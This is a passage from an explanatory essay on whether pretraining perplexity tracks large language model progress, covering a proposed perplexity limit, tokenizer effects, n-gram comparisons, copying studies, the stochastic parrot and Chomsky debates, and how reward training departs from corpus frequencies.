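| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The changes in loss look small next to the difference in what the models can do. One reason is that much of any program is easy to predict, so the average loss moves little even when a model gets much better at the difficult tokens. Loss values also don't show in advance which abilities will appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would come at which level.

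Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the same data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.80 would have taken five years at the earlier rate and would take less than nine months at the later one. The second line covers less than a year, so a few models determine its slope.

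Indices that combine many benchmark results show no such break. METR researchers suggested a reason in a note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises. They suggested that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example when they reason at length before answering. Perplexity measures the prediction of one token at a time, so it can't capture such differences. OpenAI also points out that such reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

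### Lower perplexity without fewer errors

Speech researchers had already run into a similar mismatch. In 1998 Stanley Chen, Douglas Beeferman and Roni Rosenfeld built more than thirty language models to find out how well perplexity predicts recognition errors. It predicted them very well for n-gram models trained on text similar to the test speech, but much less reliably for other kinds of models. They designed alternative measures that did better, but concluded that none was accurate enough to replace testing a model in an actual recogniser.

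The recogniser's choice between "aisle", "isle" and "mile" shows how this can happen. With the trigram model, "aisle" scored 80 and "mile" scored 3, so the recogniser chose "aisle". Suppose a second model doubles the probability of five other words in the recording, all of which the recogniser was already getting right. This takes five bits off the total for the recording. Suppose it also divides the probability of "aisle" after "down the" by 32, which adds five bits back. The two models have the same perplexity, but "aisle" now scores 2.5, so the recogniser chooses "mile". If the second model also doubled the probability of a sixth easy word, it would have the lower perplexity and the recogniser would still get "aisle" wrong.

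Large language models face the same problem, since one wrong token can break a program while barely changing the average over all tokens. But models that predict text better generally get better results. In 2024, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues found a close correlation between how well language models compress new text and their average benchmark scores. Raschka also stresses that log-perplexity does not measure success at tasks, but is fascinated by how well it matches perceived performance.

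The link between perplexity and capability could weaken if developers had a reason to break it. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, just as an unsmoothed n-gram model's is on any text containing an n-gram it hasn't seen. A company required to keep its model's perplexity above a limit might find subtler ways to raise it without making the model less capable.

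### Tokens and test text

Perplexity per token also depends on how the model divides text into tokens. If a model compresses 1,000 characters to 800 bits and its tokens average four characters, it uses 3.2 bits per token and has a perplexity of 9.2. A second model that compresses the same text to 800 bits, but whose tokens average five characters, uses 4 bits per token and has a perplexity of 16. The second model's perplexity is much worse, although both compress the text equally well.

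Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, suggests that OpenAI's graph may be flawed because the company switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If OpenAI did not correct for the switch, later models probably look slightly worse than they should, since larger vocabularies tend to have longer tokens. Measuring bits per character or byte instead of per token removes the problem, and Ivanov adjusted his figures in a similar way.

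The choice of tokens can still affect how well a model learns. Kamper shows that the choice would make no difference with a perfect model. If "York" always followed "New", encoding it would take no extra bits, so treating "New York" as one token would save no bits. Real models are limited, and in his tests a transformer with 20 million parameters needed 28.07 bits per second of speech with words as tokens and 29.56 with single sounds. Measuring in bits per second or per character rightly treats such a difference as part of the model's quality.

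The choice of test text is harder to settle. OpenAI's figures come from code, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, objected that recent models train on more code than earlier ones. Part of the steep fall might therefore reflect the extra code in training rather than a general improvement. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, but he notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

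Ivanov's measurements are indirect evidence against Ord's explanation. He calculated the perplexity of 19 models on code, web text and a mixture of other sources, using only material from after all the models' training data ended. The results on the three collections correlated strongly, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used. However, the models he tested have publicly available parameters, unlike OpenAI's.

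### Gains after pretraining

The most serious limitation is that perplexity measures only the pretrained model. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph, pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable. He concludes that most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and from models that reason before they answer, improvements that perplexity alone would not have shown.

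Kaplan, whose group published the first scaling laws in 2020, is now chief science officer at Anthropic. He replied to Pachocki on 4 December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks a limit based on loss has drawbacks that other measures would have to make up for, in particular that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches a model to solve problems, write code and be helpful.

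Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress perplexity misses. He took reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and used their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score from two things, the log-perplexity of its pretrained version and its release date:

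score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The coefficient c is the yearly rise in scores among models with the same perplexity. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so c is 52% of that rate, with an interval from 35% to 75%. The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores.

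By this estimate, about half of the progress would continue even if perplexity stopped falling, so a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. The estimate covers a period when developers could improve both pretraining and later training. With a limit on perplexity, they would probably put more effort into later training, and scores at a fixed perplexity could rise faster than 6.9 points a year.

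## Is a large language model just a very large n-gram model?

A large language model is a very large n-gram model in one exact sense. With its parameters fixed, it can use at most the last k tokens, so it gives the same next-token probabilities whenever those tokens are the same. This is the Markov assumption, with k in the thousands or hundreds of thousands instead of two or four. An enormous n-gram table could therefore hold all of its predictions.

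*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) treats the window of the last k tokens as a single state. When the model generates a token, the window drops its oldest token and adds the new one. The probability of each possible next window depends only on the current window, so the windows form a Markov chain, and generating text means running this chain from the prompt. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves the same for any model with a finite vocabulary and context window, including the early steps when the text is still shorter than the window.

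With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, an n-gram table would need 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, each with 50,000 probabilities. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. With a context of 200,000 tokens, the table would need about 10⁹⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ rows. Zekri and colleagues compare the 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of GPT-3's training text with the 10⁹⁶³² entries an n-gram table for the model would need.

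No corpus could fill such a table, and a neural network doesn't store one. It computes each row when it is needed, using the same parameters for every row. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B has about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, so its design can produce at most 2 to the power 6.5 × 10¹² different tables. That is a tiny fraction of the possible tables, since there would be 50,000 to the power 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ of them even if each row listed only the most likely token.

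The identity therefore shows what kind of function a language model is, but not how it arrives at probabilities for contexts that nobody has written. It is also a weak claim, because it holds for any machine with limited memory. Without new input, the contents of a computer's memory determine what they will be one step later. A chess program is formally a lookup table from one memory state to the next, but that doesn't explain how it chooses a move.

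Zekri and colleagues also proved that if the model generates text for long enough, the probabilities of the different windows stop depending on the prompt, much as Markov's vowels stopped depending on the letter ten places earlier. This guarantee has little practical meaning for real models. The guaranteed speed at which the prompt's influence fades depends on ε, the smallest probability of getting from any full window to any other in k steps. About 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ windows share a total probability of 1, so ε can't exceed 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁹, and under the proof the prompt's influence could last for a comparable number of windows.

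### A GPT with eight rows

In 2023, Andrej Karpathy trained a transformer small enough to write out as a table. It has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context length of three, so there are eight possible contexts. He trained it for 50 steps on the sequence 111101111011110. *GPT 是如何工作的* (ArthurChiao, 2023) is a Chinese translation of Karpathy's notebook.

| Window | What follows it in the training text | Network's probability of 1 |
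|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1 three times, 0 three times | 45% |
| 101 | Always 1 | 79% |
| 000 | The window never occurs | 73% |

Before training, all the probabilities were between 45% and 55%. Training raised the probability of 1 after 101 from 55% to 79%, closer to its count ratio of 100%. The probability of 1 after 111 fell from 55% to 45%, about as far from its count ratio of 50% as before. Karpathy expected more training to bring both rows closer to their ratios. The context in the last row never appears in the training data, so it has no count ratio. Add-one smoothing would give 50%. Karpathy attributes the network's 73% to its inductive bias, the way its design leads it to treat cases it has not seen.

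But an older method would also have favoured 1. In the training text, 1 is the only digit that ever follows a 0, so a model that backs off from 000 to a single 0 would predict 1. The toy example therefore can't show whether the network generalises better than smoothing does. Its network is also larger than the table, the reverse of the usual case, with 12,656 parameters where the table needs only eight numbers.

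As Karpathy points out, almost every input a model receives in actual use is new to it. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) shows that even short sequences can be new. The study searched a training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens for n-grams from ordinary factual questions. In one set of questions, nearly all the bigrams occurred in the corpus, but 21% of the 4-grams and 44% of the 5-grams did not. Many of the missing n-grams, such as "asked king to send him", are not obscure.

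After a phrase absent from its training data, a smoothed n-gram model has to predict from fewer of the preceding words. As a result, it got almost no answers right on LAMBADA, while GPT-3 got most of them right. Large language models must therefore make better use of contexts that were not in their training data. Even the best of Nguyen's n-gram rules differed from the transformers' top predictions between a fifth and a third of the time.

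### Stochastic parrots

The best-known claim that language models only recombine what they have seen is more about meaning than about n-gram tables. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together linguistic forms from its training data without any reference to meaning. They called it a stochastic parrot, "stochastic" meaning random. They argue that words pair a form with a meaning, and that the training text contains only the form.

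Bender and colleagues distinguish transformers from n-gram models. They note that n-gram models capture only local dependencies, while transformers can write text that seems coherent over whole paragraphs. But they say that this coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". People understand one another by working out what the speaker believes and intends, and readers do the same with generated text, although no speaker intended anything by it.

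Part of the argument began as a criticism of n-gram models. The computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones objected that users of language models must choose among three poor options. They can treat a task as decoding a noisy channel, which makes sense for speech recognition but rarely elsewhere. They can use the model as a convenient tool and give up on understanding the task. Or they can assume a statistical relation between inputs, outputs and meanings that is known to be false. Bender and colleagues consider her objection just as relevant to transformers.

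The parrot description contains two claims that need different evidence. Researchers can measure whether models stitch together pieces of their training text. Whether the resulting text refers to anything depends partly on what meaning is, so counting n-grams cannot settle it.

### How much do models copy?

N-gram models write new sentences too, as Shannon's word-pair sample showed. An unsmoothed trigram model can generate only trigrams from its corpus, but most of the ten-word sequences it generates will be new. A test for copying should therefore look at whether short sequences of words are new, and whether the new combinations make sense.

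McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, compared text from four kinds of neural network with people's writing from the same collections. Three of the networks trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and 2% to 3% of the word pairs they generated did not occur in the training text or earlier in the passage, compared with 6% in human text. Most of the generated 5-grams were new, as were almost all the longer sequences. For one of the networks, Transformer-XL, 74% of the generated sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had. GPT-2 coined words such as "IKEA-ness".

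These results are hard to explain by simple stitching, but the networks sometimes copied long passages, including some of more than 1,000 words by GPT-2. All three Wikipedia networks generated the same 100-word passage, which occurs 56 times in the training text, in a series of near-identical articles about the annual Boat Race. McCoy and colleagues also read GPT-2's new text closely and found that it was mostly grammatical but fairly often contradicted itself. They say their main tests measure form, not meaning.

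Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, repeated the measurement with models of up to 12 billion parameters. Their index covers all 334 billion tokens of the Pile, the models' training corpus. For comparison, they used scientific papers and Reddit posts written after the corpus was collected.

| Share of n-grams absent from the training corpus | Later human text | Pythia, 12 billion parameters |
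|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 5% | 8% |
| 10 tokens | 98% | 93% |
| 100 tokens | 100% | 99% |

The model combined neighbouring tokens in new ways slightly more often than people did, but it also repeated long sequences more often. Many of the repeated passages were software licences and standard pieces of code. One run of 64 tokens from the Apache licence occurs 45,000 times in the corpus.

Merrill and colleagues found that models copy long sequences from their training data more than people do, while McCoy and colleagues found that they copy less. The choice of human text probably explains the difference. When Merrill and colleagues used held-out text from the Pile, the collection the model was trained on, the model looked more original than people at every length, because much of the held-out text has duplicates in the training data. About 14% of the held-out documents shared a run of 100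 tokens with the training data. McCoy and colleagues also took their human text from the same collections as the training text.

The two studies also disagree about short sequences, possibly because they picked tokens differently. McCoy and colleagues let the models choose only among the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Merrill and colleagues drew from all possible tokens, and found that narrowing the choice makes text less original. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, the share of new 10-grams fell from 93% to 71%.

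Larger models copied more from their training text. For each token, Merrill and colleagues found the longest run of tokens ending there that also occurs in the training corpus. The average length was 4.2 tokens for the smallest model, 6.2 for the largest and 4.7 for the later human text. A bigger network has more room to memorise, so scale alone doesn't steadily reduce copying.

Exact matching misses paraphrases. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, therefore used embeddings of whole passages to search for training passages with a similar meaning. They divided each similarity score by the typical score of comparable human text. With models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, they found that reuse extends over much longer stretches than word matches suggest. Reuse was strongest when the models wrote without a prompt. The output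 of instruction-tuned models was less similar to the corpus than that of their pretrained versions.

But text can differ greatly from the corpus without being insightful. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, a pretrained model answered that it is not harmful, and the instruction-tuned version answered that it could cause a blockage. The second answer counted as far more novel, and the benchmark marked both as correct although they contradict each other. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) similarly reports that text with many new n-grams often makes less sense in context.

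### Chomsky's objection and the replies

Noam Chomsky's arguments of the 1950s concerned unseen sequences and nested sentences. Neural networks have answered much of his argument about unseen sequences. He later objected that prediction is the wrong goal. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) contrast the human mind, which needs little information and looks for explanations, with ChatGPT, which they call a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". They argue that such systems can't tell the possible from the impossible, so a language model would learn a language no human could acquire as easily as it would learn a real one.

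An n-gram model predicts English written backwards as well as it predicts ordinary English, because, as Shannon argued, English is equally uncertain in both directions. Transformers behave differently in at least some cases. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on English with the words shuffled or with verb endings moved several words to the right, and the models learned these artificial languages less well than ordinary English.

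Some replies to Chomsky's essay were more about him than about his argument. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *The False Promise of Chomskyism* attacks the essay and quotes the linguist Christopher Manning, who found it "a little sad" that a former innovator was now resisting new approaches. Steven Piantadosi, who studies language and cognition, instead argued in 2023 that language models learn grammar from text without built-in grammatical principles, which undermines the claim that children must be born with such principles. But the models learn from trillions of tokens, far more than any child hears, so they show that grammar can be learned from text, not that children learn it this way.

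In 2025, Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argued that language models don't replace linguistic theory but are relevant to it. They described the models as working examples of how a system can acquire grammar gradually from use, and said linguists can experiment on them. Peter Norvig, then at Google, had defended statistical models in similar terms in 2011. He conceded that nobody can understand billions of parameters by reading them, but argued that researchers can learn from where a model succeeds and fails.

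This dispute is about what a model of language is for. A low cross-entropy does not explain why human languages share certain features, but large language models have largely shown that statistics from text are enough to produce grammatical sentences.

### After pretraining, no corpus to match

These comparisons with n-gram models work best for pretrained models, because pretraining has the same target as counting and the later stages do not. *State of GPT* (Karpathy, 2023) lists three later stages: supervised finetuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Supervised finetuning still minimises cross-entropy, but on example answers, so the model shifts towards the frequencies of a smaller, selected corpus. Reward modelling trains a second network to score answers by how much people would prefer them. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of answers with high scores.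 For problems with checkable answers, a program can supply the score instead.

The target is now the average reward:

average reward = Σ P(answer) × R(answer)

Suppose that in a hypothetical corpus, the words "The capital of Australia is" come before "Sydney" 60% of the time and before "Canberra" 40% of the time. The ideal pretrained model gives these same probabilities, because they minimise cross-entropy. If a correct answer then earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward equals the probability of "Canberra", so it is highest when that probability is 100%.

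Training changes the score of each answer in proportion to P(answer) × (R(answer) − average reward). With a step size of 1, the score of "Canberra" rises by 0.4 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.24 and that of "Sydney" falls by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. After the softmax, the probability of "Canberra" has risen from 40% to 52%. One step has made the rarer answer the more probable one, and the update has no term that returns the probabilities to the ratio of counts in the corpus.

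Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best probabilities become

P(answer) = P_pretrained(answer) × exp(R(answer)/β) / Z

where Z makes them add up to 1. With β = 0.5, "Canberra" gets 83%. The formula shows how much the corpus still matters. It supplies the starting probabilities, and an answer to which the pretrained model gave zero would stay at zero whatever its reward. But the result no longer estimates the frequencies of any text the model has trained on.

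Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, argues that such training mainly controls a model's output and changes its representation of language very little. He points out that earlier GPT models handled the meanings of words and sentences similarly without it, though he notes that other philosophers disagree. His claim may well be right about word meanings, but it doesn't extend to problem solving. Ivanov estimates that about half of the recent gains in benchmark scores came at a fixed perplexity.

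Training with rewards also weakens one premise of the stochastic parrot argument. Bender and colleagues wrote about models that learn from linguistic form alone. A reward for a program that passes its tests depends on what the program does when it runs, not just on how the code is worded. Training therefore no longer depends on form alone, though whether this gives the model access to meaning is still disputed.

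### Written reasoning and outside tools

A model that answers at once has to do all its work in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Asked for 17 + 26 + 38 + 45, it must produce the first digit of the total immediately. If it first writes "17 + 26 = 43, 43 + 38 = 81, 81 + 45 = 126", each step needs only one addition, and attention can fetch the previous result from the context. The probability of an answer becomes a sum over all the reasoning that might come before it:

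P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

Every factor is still a product of next-token probabilities. In the imaginary table, a direct answer uses the row for the question, while a reasoned answer moves through thousands of rows, and the model writes the text that determines which row comes next. The context then serves as working memory. Karpathy calculated that a context of 32,000 tokens, the longest that the original GPT-4 accepted, takes up about 64 kilobytes, the same as the memory of a Commodore 64 home computer. An n-gram model gains little from writing out its steps, because they soon fall outside its context and its corpus rarely contains the exact numbers of a new problem.

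New mathematics is hardest to explain if models only recombine phrases. One of the models in the loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 has produced groundbreaking mathematics. The training text can't contain the proof of a result that nobody had proved. A proof also needs more than wording that sounds right from one phrase to the next, because each step has to follow from earlier ones that may be pages back. The definitions and known theorems in such a proof come from the training text, just as a mathematician takes them from earlier work.

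Tools break the formal identity itself. The model is still a function of its last k tokens, but the text that the model and its tools produce together is no longer a Markov chain of order k. Karpathy noted that the finite-state analysis quickly fails once text arrives from outside, for example when a search engine adds results to the context. The next window then depends on the search engine as well as on the model's probabilities. A model that can save notes to a file and read them back can also use information that left its window long ago.
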